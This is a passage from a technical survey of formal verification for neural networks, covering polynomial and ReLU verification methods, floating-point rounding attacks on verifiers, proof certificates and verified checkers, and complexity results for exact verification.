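Alexandr and colleagues also studied an attention module without the usual softmax, which makes it a cubic polynomial. With ten inputs, the ED degree ranged from 7 to 1,155, depending on the module's shape, compared with 3,069 for a typical cubic.

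Only real critical points can be the nearest boundary point, and there are usually far fewer of them than complex ones. For random networks with one very wide hidden layer, the expected number of real critical points grows no faster than d^(n/2), while the number of complex ones grows roughly as dⁿ. The algorithm still has to find the complex ones, because it cannot identify the real ones in advance.

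#### The homotopy algorithm

Homotopy continuation starts from an easy system of equations with known solutions and gradually changes it into the system to be solved. If G is the easy system and F the target, the program solves

γ(1 − t)·G + t·F = 0

as t goes from 0 to 1, where γ is a random complex number. Each solution of G traces a path. The program takes a small step along the path's tangent, corrects the result with Newton's method, and repeats. Alexandr and colleagues illustrate this by changing x³ − 1 into x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8. The three paths end at 2 and at 1 ± √3·i, and only the first is real. With real numbers alone, two solutions could meet and disappear on the way, but a random complex γ avoids such meetings with probability one.

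The program then keeps the real endpoints and computes the smallest distance from any of them to ξ. It certifies the classification if this distance is greater than ε.

The equations describe the original network and the true distance exactly, with no relaxation and no tolerance added to the property. If the boundary is smooth and the program finds every critical point, the smallest distance to a real critical point is the true margin. However, the program computes with approximate numbers and treats a solution as real if its imaginary part is below a chosen threshold. If it loses a solution path or misjudges an imaginary part, it could miss the nearest point and report too large a margin.

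Breiding and colleagues explain that numerical path tracking cannot rule out that some paths failed, but that no solution is missing if the number of certified solutions reaches a known upper bound. The Krawczyk test can certify the solutions, and for a network with four inputs and four cubed neurons, the ED degree gives an upper bound of 45. If ξ or the weights are exceptional and there are fewer than 45 solutions, this argument cannot show that all of them were found.

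The equations can also miss a point where B touches zero without crossing it, because ∇B is zero there. If B = p + 1, the only boundary point on [0, 2] is √2, where the slope is zero. The second equation then requires x = ξ, so the system has no solution at √2 unless ξ = √2. A separate search for points where both B and ∇B are zero would find these points.

Alexandr and colleagues trained benchmark networks with 8 inputs, 6 or 10 hidden neurons, two classes, and squared or cubed activations. Following SoundnessBench, they planted a wrong answer near the edge of the permitted region in half of the 160 test cases, and the program found a violation in all 80. Each case took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds with squared activations and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubed ones. Cubed networks with 10 hidden neurons took slightly less time to verify than those with 6, although the formula gives 765 critical points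 for the larger networks and 189 for the smaller. The running time may depend more on which terms appear in the polynomial, since these determine the easy system and the number of paths.

### Replacing tanh with a polynomial

Algebraic methods can also prove properties of tanh networks indirectly. A verifier replaces each activation with a polynomial, bounds the error, and shows that the absolute value of the resulting polynomial always exceeds the bound on the total output error. If a network has one hidden layer and each activation has an error of at most ε, the output error is at most ε times the sum of the absolute output weights. In deeper networks, each layer multiplies the earlier errors by its weights and the steepest slope of its activations, then adds its own error.

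The tanh network d(x) = 2·tanh(x/2) − tanh(x) shows the steps on [1, 2]:

1. Replace each tanh with the parabola through its values at the two ends and the midpoint of its input range, which is [0.5, 1] for the first neuron and [1, 2] for the second.
2. Bound the errors. The standard formula for interpolation, with a bound on the third derivative of tanh, gives at most 0.0007 for the first neuron and 0.0054 for the second.
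3. Combine them. The output error is at most 2 × 0.0007 + 0.0054 = 0.0068.
4. Bound the polynomial. The resulting parabola has Bernstein coefficients of about 0.163, 0.369 and 0.559, so it is at least 0.162.

So d is at least 0.155 on [1, 2], close to its true minimum of about 0.163. A single pass of interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.040.

*POLAR* (2021) automates this approach for neural-network controllers. It builds a Bernstein polynomial from an activation's values at equally spaced points, then bounds the error using samples and a limit on how fast the activation can change. This requires only continuity, so it also works for activations with kinks. *POLAR-Express* (2023) gives tighter bounds for convex and concave functions. The Bernstein polynomial of a ReLU is never below the ReLU, and the two differ most at the kink.

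For the ReLU network f on [0, 2], this sharper bound gives the exact range. The second neuron's input x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, and the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial of its ReLU is x²/4, which is too large by at most 0.25. Therefore

x − x²/2 + 0.25 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − x²/2 + 0.75.

Since x − x²/2 lies between 0 and 0.5, the range of f lies in [0.25, 1.25]. Subtracting 0.25 proves that g is nonnegative because, as with linear expressions, the approximation is exact at both ends of the neuron's input range.

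Composing polynomials across layers multiplies their degrees, so replacing the activations in five layers with cubics could produce a polynomial of degree 243. Taylor models limit this growth by moving high-order terms into the error interval, which widens the bounds. *BERN-NN* (2022) reports processing networks with more than 1,000 neurons in under two minutes, with tighter output bounds than the verifier α-CROWN.

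If a strict sign property holds for a continuous network on a bounded box, it holds with a positive margin, so the indirect route can prove it with accurate enough approximations. Like an ordinary Taylor model, the indirect route usually fails at an exact zero, such as the zero of d at x = 0.

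## Rounding errors, solver bugs and checkable proofs

The methods described so far prove statements about functions on the real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after most operations, so a correct proof may not apply to it. Many verifiers also round, and they are large programs that can contain bugs, so a verifier may report a property as proved when its proof is invalid.

### What changes when the network runs

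Tsao and Talbot explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that a 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight bits for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Most real numbers, including 0.1, fall between two such numbers. The processor rounds the result of each addition or multiplication, so the order of operations can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

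Each neuron adds up many products, and software libraries choose the order of addition to suit the processor. This choice alone can change the sign of an output. Suppose we extend f with a neuron that adds three constants,

s = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216,

and define h(x) = f(x) − 2·ReLU(1 − s). In real arithmetic s is 1, so h equals f and is positive on [0, 2]. But 32-bit numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. A program that adds from left to right rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216 and gets s = 0. It then computes f(x) − 2, which is negative on the whole region. A program that cancels the two large numbers first gets s = 1 and a positive output.

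Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that, for any target function, some floating-point network exactly matches the function's rounded values at every floating-point input between −1 and 1. This holds even if the activation function is the identity, although such a network would be linear in exact real arithmetic. The theorem concerns specially constructed weights and is not evidence that trained networks behave this way.

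Verifiers also tend to check an exported copy of a network instead of the program that will run. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, warns that someone may then prove a property of something other than what the deployed system executes.

### Certified networks that misbehaved

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained small classifiers on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). MIPVerify had certified that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel for MNIST, or 2/255 for CIFAR-10, would alter the predicted class of certain images. The attack on each image had three steps:

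1. Darken the image until the verifier only just certifies it. Reducing the brightness factor by less than another 10⁻⁷ would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that leaves the correct class with the smallest lead over the others. This lead is now close to zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel and keep those that reduce the lead, until rounding errors make it negative.

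They tried 32 images from each collection on five implementations of the same network, 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. Of these, 32 came from an implementation that used the Winograd algorithm, which rearranges the arithmetic for speed and has larger rounding errors.

The attack depends on inputs with almost no margin. Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its looseness acted as a safety margin. This protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN certified but that gave wrong answers in all five implementations. Its scores differed by only about 10⁻⁷, but an extra layer could multiply them by 10⁷ to make them look normal. They therefore reject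 the simple remedy of verifying a property for changes up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding in a verifier's integer-programming solver to construct networks whose true robustness differed radically from the value the verifier computed. They could also use this method to hide a backdoor, a planted fault that a chosen input pattern triggers.

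Verifiers that use interval bounds with outward rounding resist that attack, but in 2025 Szász and colleagues built networks that mislead them too. These networks detect features of the environment they run in, such as the order or precision of operations, much as s does in the example above. In the targeted environment, the network switches its classes. All the verifiers the researchers tested were vulnerable.

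### Outward rounding in the program's own order

Outward rounding can also cover the deployed program if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and precision. Adding the three constants in s from left to right gives the interval [16,777,216, 16,777,218] after the first step and [0, 2] after the second. The second interval contains both 0 and 1, so the verifier correctly leaves the sign of h undecided. A verifier that cancels the large numbers first gets exactly [1, 1] and certifies h, although the left-to-right program returns negative values. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

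Tsao and Talbot's 2026 solver JET brings outward rounding to graphics processors. Like dReal, it uses branch and prune. It passes bounds forwards from the inputs and backwards from the negated property, and it splits boxes only along the input dimensions. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each remaining box to look for a counterexample. If it finds none and some boxes are still undecided at a width of 10⁻⁶, it returns "unknown".

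They compared JET with four other verifiers on nine of the 100 queries in a competition benchmark, with a limit of five minutes each. To test the solvers themselves, they switched off the separate attack programs that some verifiers run first.

| Verifier | Processor | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | Ordinary | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α-β-CROWN | Graphics | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | Either | 8 | 0 | 1 |
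| PyRAT, rounding outward | Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, without outward rounding | Graphics | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | Ordinary | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | Either | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong answer was a claim that no violation existed. JET made no mistakes, but it settled only two queries, both by finding a counterexample. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, though the experiment does not rule out other bugs. α-β-CROWN made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used attacks and an integer-programming solver.

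### Exact fractions and coarse grids

A solver that computes with fractions avoids rounding. Jia and Rinard see three obstacles to using one on large networks. Nobody had shown that exact solvers would be fast enough, and the verifier would have to compute every neuron's bounds exactly. The result would also apply only to a program that evaluates the network exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that did so. This last obstacle is manageable for a small learned component. The allocation mechanism of Dehghan and colleagues runs its network in ball arithmetic and acts only on proved signs, so its decisions follow the real-valued function.

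Jia and Rinard also suggest making the numbers coarse enough to remove rounding errors. If every activation and every weight is a multiple of 1/16, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 1/256. If the program's total error is less than 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition.

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) rejects wide safety margins, exact arithmetic and heavy quantization as too inefficient for practical use with networks on small embedded devices.

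### Verifying the program bit by bit

Quantization means running a network with low-precision numbers, often 8-bit integers, to save time and memory. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) verify such networks exactly as they run. Each neuron adds integer products, drops the lowest bits of the sum and limits the result to a fixed range. Its output therefore changes in steps, which makes the linear programs that work well for ReLU networks very inefficient. Henzinger and colleagues instead translate every operation into bit-vector logic, which describes numbers as rows of bits, and pass the query to an SMT solver. By fixing known values in advance and removing unnecessary bits, they made verification up to a thousand times faster than it was with earlier tools.

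They also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the property is a bit-vector formula. That makes it at least as hard as every problem a program can solve with memory polynomial in the input size. Researchers generally believe that some of these problems are harder than any in NP, the class that contains the verification of real-valued ReLU networks. The formulas in the theorem combine numbers with bitwise "and", "or" and "not", and test whether they are equal.

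The proof uses the network's outputs as truth tables. For the statement "for every bit a, there is a bit b that differs from a", one part of the network always outputs the two-bit number 01, which lists the possible values of a. Another part reads an input and outputs a two-bit number that lists a choice of b for each a. The property requires the two numbers to differ in both places. The output 10 meets this requirement, so the statement is true. In the statement "there is a bit b that differs from every bit a", b cannot depend on a, so the second part can output only 00 or 11. Neither differs from 01 in both places, so the statement is false.

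The theorem by Henzinger and colleagues relies on very wide numbers. A statement with k "for every" variables needs numbers 2ᵏ bits wide, and a query can specify that width with a short numeral. If the width is fixed at 8 or 32 bits, running the network on a violating input quickly confirms the violation, so the problem is in NP. Henzinger and colleagues offer the theorem to explain why tools for quantized networks handle smaller networks, but it does not show that verifying ordinary 8-bit networks is harder than verifying real-valued ones.

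When numbers have a fixed width, a program can also settle the question by trying every input. A single 32-bit input has 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion, which take about four seconds to check at a billion evaluations per second. About 1.07 billion of these values lie in [0, 2], so checking f or g takes about one second. Exhaustive checking also works when the output is exactly zero. The 32-bit program for g returns 0 at both ends of the region and never returns a negative number.

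The result covers rounding, order of operations and hardware, provided the check runs the deployed program on the deployed processor and the program always returns the same output for the same input.

Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and checking them all at the same speed would take about 585 years. Exhaustive checking can handle more inputs if each has fewer bits. Four 8-bit inputs have 2³² combinations, and checking every combination of five would take about 18 minutes.

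Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a ReLU network with nonnegative weights remains monotone when computed with rounding, as long as the order of operations is fixed. Running the program at the lowest and highest corners of a box therefore gives its exact minimum and maximum output over that box, without enumerating the inputs.

### Certificates for a negative answer

A solver can show that a property fails by giving an input that violates it. If it reports that no violation exists, other evidence is needed, such as a proof certificate, which records the steps of the solver's proof so that a simpler program can check them.

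The case analysis of f on [0, 2] gives a small example. If the second neuron is active, an x with f(x) ≤ 0 must satisfy

x − 2.25 ≥ 0 and 2 − x ≥ 0.

Adding these inequalities gives −0.25 ≥ 0, which is false, so no such x exists. If the neuron is inactive, x must satisfy −x − 0.25 ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0, and these add up to the same contradiction. A complete certificate consists of the split on this neuron and the multipliers, here 1 and 1 in each case. The check does not depend on how the solver found them.

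Farkas's lemma guarantees that this works. A finite system of inequalities of the form "linear expression ≥ 0" has no solution exactly when some combination of them, with nonnegative multipliers, gives "negative number ≥ 0". If the coefficients are fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, describes a checker that uses exact arithmetic to test that the multipliers are nonnegative, all the variables cancel, and the remaining constant is negative. The solver can therefore search with floating-point numbers. Rounding errors in the multipliers can make the checker reject a certificate for a true statement, but never accept one for a false statement. In a system with d variables, at most d + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that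 the checking time grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

Strict inequalities need an additional rule. The query for g is whether g(x) < 0 for some x, and its active case requires x − 2 > 0 and 2 − x ≥ 0. These add up to 0 > 0, which is a contradiction only because the first inequality is strict. Gokavarapu's three tests would reject this certificate because the constant is zero.

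### Marabou's proof trees and a verified checker

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how the verifier Marabou records its search as a proof tree. The root contains the network's equations, bounds on every variable and the list of ReLU neurons. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf contains one multiplier per equation. To check a leaf, a program multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results. The sum should equal zero, so if the leaf's bounds force it to be negative, they contradict the equations.

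In the first evaluation, the checker could not derive a contradiction at 77 leaves. A user also has to trust Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof recording starts.

The tree grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes recorded facts that the proof does not need. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a simplified network, then separately proving that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

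Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it could itself contain errors. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced it with one that they proved correct. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program that runs is the one in the theorem, and it computes with exact numbers. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the query at its root has no solution. The proof has three parts:

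1. If the checker accepts a leaf, the linear constraints there have no solution. This needs only the easy direction of Farkas's lemma, because a solution would make the combination both negative and nonnegative.
2. Every solution at a branching point also satisfies the bounds of at least one branch, so a split never loses a solution.
3. By induction from the leaves upwards, the root has no solution.

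Desmartin and colleagues measured running times on two sets of queries, counting only queries with proofs smaller than 5 MB. Both checkers accepted every proof. The table gives average times in seconds.

| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Verification by Marabou | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| Original checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
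| Imandra checker | 24.64 | 26.72 |

The verified checker takes nearly five times as long to check a proof as Marabou takes to find it. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of this slowness to storing data in simple lists, which make the program easier to prove correct but slower to run. They also switched off some of Marabou's optimisations because the checker does not support the proofs these generate.

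With the theorem, a user doesn't have to trust Marabou's search or arithmetic, but still has to trust Imandra and the translation of the network and property into a query. The conclusion also holds only for exact real arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

### Proofs inside Lean and Dafny

A proof assistant can also verify a network without an external solver. LeanCert's *Neural Network Verification Example* does this in Lean for a network that computes ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(x + y), with both inputs within 0.1 of 0.5. Its theorem states that, for all real inputs in this box, the output lies in the interval that LeanCert's interval arithmetic computes. Calculated by hand, that interval is [0.8, 1.4], while the true range is [0.8, 1.2].

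The accompanying text describes the output as 2x, which is wrong when x is less than y. At (0.4, 0.6), the output is 1, but 2x is 0.8. This error doesn't affect the theorem because Lean checks only the formal definitions. A user has to trust Lean's proof checker and confirm that those definitions describe the intended network.

Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, verified the component of VERAPAK that divides input regions into the smaller boxes VERAPAK passes to an external verifier. They modelled this component in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, and proved that the boxes together cover the original region, that their interiors do not overlap, and that the splitting always ends.

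The termination proof limits how many more times each region can be split. The smallest gap between 32-bit floating-point numbers is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so an interval of width 2 can be halved at most 150 times. The search must therefore end, but it may not end quickly, because 150 rounds of halving can produce 2¹⁵⁰ pieces. It may also end without a definite answer. With plain interval bounds, the last piece for g, next to x = 2, would still be undecided.

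The proofs assume that the external verifier is correct and always finishes, and that NumPy's sorting function works as specified. The Dafny model also uses real numbers, while the Python program rounds. For example, in 64-bit arithmetic, the published formula for splitting [0, 1] into ten slices leaves a small gap between the sixth slice, which ends at 0.6, and the seventh, which starts at 0.6000000000000001. The gap contains infinitely many real numbers but no 64-bit number. To look for differences between the model and the program, the researchers test whether the program satisfies the properties they proved in Dafny on automatically generated inputs.

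## How the cost of an exact answer grows

A procedure that always ends may still take too long to be useful. Complexity theory describes how running time grows with the length of the query, meaning the number of symbols needed to write down the network, the region and the property. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length. If the time grows as the cube of the length, doubling the length multiplies the time by eight, whereas if it grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the length, adding a single symbol doubles the time.

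### Why ReLU verification is NP-complete

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a program can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use a list of neuron phases as evidence that some input violates the property. They don't use the input itself because its coordinates are real numbers, which might have too many digits to read in polynomial time. Once the phases are fixed, a linear program determines in polynomial time whether some input with those phases violates the property. So if any input violates the property, some violating input has a manageable number of digits.

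A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. To prove hardness, it is enough to translate one problem already known to be NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange use 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d).

Each bracket is a clause. Making b and c true and the other two false satisfies all three clauses.

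The translation represents true as 1 and false as 0, and builds the formula from small pieces of network called gadgets:

- **Not:** 1 − x.
- **Or:** 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- **And:** the sum of the clauses' outputs, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.
- **Bool:** ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

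The last gadget is needed because a network's inputs can be fractions. If every input is ½, every "or" gadget outputs 1, so even a contradictory formula would appear satisfied. The original proof by Katz and colleagues had a gadget for the same purpose, but it accepted every number between 0 and 1. Their theorem was correct, and Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof.

They also showed that one hidden layer is enough. For the formula above, the network is

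N = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| + |d − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a − b + c − 1) − ReLU(b − c − d).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so there are 11 hidden neurons. When all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to 2 if every input is 0 or 1, and to less otherwise. When every input is 0 or 1, each of the last three terms subtracts 1 if its clause is false and nothing if it is true. So N reaches 2 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. It equals 2 at (0, 1, 1, 0), 1 at (0, 0, 0, 0), where the first clause is false, and 0 when every input is ½.

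Deciding the range property "N stays below 2 on this box" therefore decides whether the formula has a solution. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs only 2n + m neurons, so the translation is fast. Verification remains NP-hard even if the only weights and biases allowed are zero, one positive value and one negative value.

An exact verifier that ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most researchers believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. If P = NP, such a verifier exists. Even if P and NP differ, the running time of exact verification could grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

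NP-completeness also affects the length of proof certificates. Bournez and colleagues note that deciding whether a property holds for every input is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly. Unless NP and coNP are equal, some true properties of ReLU networks have no certificate of polynomial length in any format, although Marabou's proof trees may still be larger than necessary.

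### Counting phases, regions and grid cells

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a worst case in which plain case analysis checks every combination of phases. An ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Most of these combinations cannot occur if the network has few inputs. A neuron in the first hidden layer changes phase where its weighted sum is zero, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. The two neurons of f change phase at 0 and 1. These points divide the line into three intervals, so only three of the four combinations ever occur. With two inputs, h lines divide the plane into at most 1 + h + h(h − 1)/2 regions. For n inputs, the maximum is

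C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + … + C(h, n),

where C(h, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of h.

A grid grows with the number of inputs, not the number of neurons. The table compares the two kinds of growth for a layer of 50 ReLUs and a grid that divides each side of the input box into eight parts.

| Inputs | Most linear regions for 50 ReLUs | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 8 |
| 2 | 1,276 | 64 |
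| 5 | 2,369,936 | 32,768 |
| 784 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 10⁷⁰⁸ |

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Halving the range of each input just once would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes, so a verifier for images cannot cover the input region with small boxes. With 50 neurons, the number of regions stops growing once there are 50 inputs, because it has then reached 2⁵⁰, the number of possible combinations of neuron states. This is why splitting on inputs suits small learned components, while verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons.

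### One hidden layer with few inputs

For a fixed number of inputs n, a single hidden layer of h units has at most a constant times hⁿ regions, which is polynomial in h. Solving one linear program per region therefore takes polynomial time.

On a box, an even simpler method is to evaluate the network at every corner of its linear regions. Because the network is linear on each region, its minimum and maximum occur at these corners. Each corner is a point where n surfaces meet, drawn from the neurons' switching surfaces and the sides of the box. For f on [0, 2], the corners are 0, 1 and 2, where f is 0.25, 1.25 and 0.25. Unlike the 201 tests in the first section, these three evaluations prove the exact range, because they include every point where the slope can change.

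Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, used this method on networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs. For each network, the 32 switching planes and the six sides of the input box give 8,436 sets of three planes. The program found where each set meets, discarded points outside the box and evaluated the network at the rest. On 44 networks, the results matched a mixed-integer solver's to within 10⁻¹⁴.

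The power n makes the number of regions grow faster with the number of neurons when there are more inputs. With five inputs, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of regions by about 32. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives evidence that no method can avoid this kind of growth. It translates the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph into a sign question about a ReLU network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. Researchers generally believe that the time needed for the graph problem must grow like the size of the graph raised to a power proportional to k. If so, the time for verification must also involve a power that rises with the number of inputs.

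Each additional layer can multiply the number of regions. Within each region of the first layer, the next layer's neurons receive linear functions of the inputs, so they can cut that region into further parts. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so it has at most 2,369,936⁶ regions, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸. This is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, but still far too many to list.

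Even with a single input variable, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The function 2·g rises from 0 to 2 and falls back to 0 on [0, 2], so it can be applied to its own output. Applying it twice gives a graph with two peaks and four linear pieces, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. Twenty applications use 40 neurons and produce 1,048,576 pieces.

### Deep networks with four neurons per layer

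Verification remains hard for narrow networks if their depth is unrestricted. Bournez and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each layer. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time. The case of two neurons per layer is open.

The network simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that has a finite number of internal states and reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network stores a tape of bits as one number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for each 0 and 3 for each 1. The tape 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64.

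Numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap between the two intervals allows a continuous function to read the digit:

first(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − ½) − 8·ReLU(x − ¾).

This equals 1 on the lower interval and 3 on the upper one. Subtracting it from 4x removes the first digit from the tape. For x = 31/64, the first digit is 1, and 4x − 1 = 60/64, which is 0.33 in base 4. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number even though their first digits differ.

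The network keeps four numbers: the tape to the left of the machine's reading head, the state together with the rest of the tape, a scratch value and an error flag. It needs the flag because the input region is a box, and almost none of the points in a box are valid codes. Without the flag, the network might map an invalid point into the target region, and the verifier would then answer "yes" regardless of what the machine does. The network cannot convert its inputs into valid codes first, because every continuous function from a box into the set of valid codes is constant.

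The network checks the leading digits before each simulated step. For example, the input 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and its first digit after the point, 0, is not allowed. The check returns an error of 1/2, which raises the flag to 1/2. The flag can never decrease, and it must be 0 in the target region, so this input cannot count as a violation.

Bournez and colleagues prove NP-hardness using a machine that checks proposed solutions to a problem in NP. The input region includes every possible tape, so some input leads to the accepting state within T steps exactly when a solution exists.

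For a network that runs repeatedly on its own output, the difficulty of an exact answer depends on how the limit T on the number of steps is written. If T is written as a row of T marks, the query is about as long as the written-out computation, and the problem is NP-complete. If T is written in binary, a short query can describe a very long computation. For example, a controller that acts ten times a second takes 864,000 steps in a day, a number with only 20 binary digits. With a binary limit, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which checking the evidence may take exponential time. With no limit, it is undecidable, for the reasons given in the discussion of unlimited iteration.

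The result for a binary limit does not depend on whether P equals NP, because no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* that this follows from NEXP being provably different from NP. They prove the same level of difficulty for certain low-precision networks that take graphs as inputs. Their problem becomes NP-complete if the query limits the number of nodes in the graph.

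### Why a tolerance does not remove the difficulty

Nobody knows an exact procedure that always finishes for networks with tanh or other smooth activations. Allowing a tolerance guarantees that the search finishes for these networks, but does not make it fast. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that finding a network's extreme outputs to within a tolerance is NP-complete for activations such as ReLU and sigmoid.

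Bournez and colleagues show that six neurons per layer are enough for this. In their version of the problem, the verifier must answer "yes" if some output lies within δ of a target region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. If the closest output is between δ and 2δ away, either answer is acceptable, much as with dReal. The problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish and most other common activations.

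The proof converts the four-neuron ReLU network into a smooth one. In each layer, four neurons carry the four stored numbers forward, and the other two approximate a ReLU. The total error stays below δ/4, which is too small to turn a clear "yes" into a clear "no". For the ReLU network, even estimating the smallest output with an error below ¼ is NP-hard. A network can therefore be hard to verify even if none of its outputs is close to the limit.

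### Polynomial activations and the class ∃ℝ

Exact verification of polynomial networks belongs to the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. This class contains every problem that can be translated in polynomial time into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and is probably larger, though nobody has proved that it is. Every problem in ∃ℝ can be solved with polynomial memory.

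Wurm (2023) proved in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* that verification is ∃ℝ-complete for every nonlinear polynomial activation. Membership in ∃ℝ is straightforward, because a query is already a polynomial system with one equation per neuron. For hardness, a network of squaring neurons can evaluate any polynomial system, and a property can require the system's equations to hold. Wurm also proved that verification is ∃ℝ-hard for the exponential function and several sigmoid-shaped activations. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists training a neural network as a related entry.

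These problems are difficult to place in NP because the evidence for a violation can be hard to write down or check exactly. A ReLU query that has a violating input has one whose coordinates are fractions of manageable length, but a polynomial network may not. For the network p(x) = (x² − 2)² − 1 and the query "does some x in [0, 2] have p(x) ≤ −1?", the only such input is √2, which is not a fraction. Even when the input is simple, the exact output can be very long. A chain of 20 squaring neurons turns ½ into a number with more than a million zeros after the binary point.

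Products can also arise without any activation function. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks whose neurons only compute weighted sums. If the weights are known, the network is a single linear formula, and a linear program can verify it in polynomial time. If each weight is known only to lie within a tolerance, a signal that passes through two layers is multiplied by two unknown numbers, and the problem becomes ∃ℝ-complete, however tight the tolerances are. The proof needs a way to force some unknown weights to be equal, and the complexity without one is unknown.

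Cylindrical algebraic decomposition can take much longer than problems in ∃ℝ require. Its projection step combines polynomials in pairs, so eliminating one variable can roughly square their number. Ten polynomials in five variables could become about 100, then 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ by the time only one variable is left. This repeated squaring makes the running time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Every problem in ∃ℝ has an algorithm that uses polynomial memory and therefore takes at most singly exponential time. Verification only requires deciding whether a suitable input exists, whereas the decomposition can also handle formulas that mix "there exists" with "for all".

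### Worst cases and trained networks

All of these theorems describe the hardest queries of a given length. The networks in the proofs encode logical formulas or Turing machines, and there is no reason to expect training to produce such networks.

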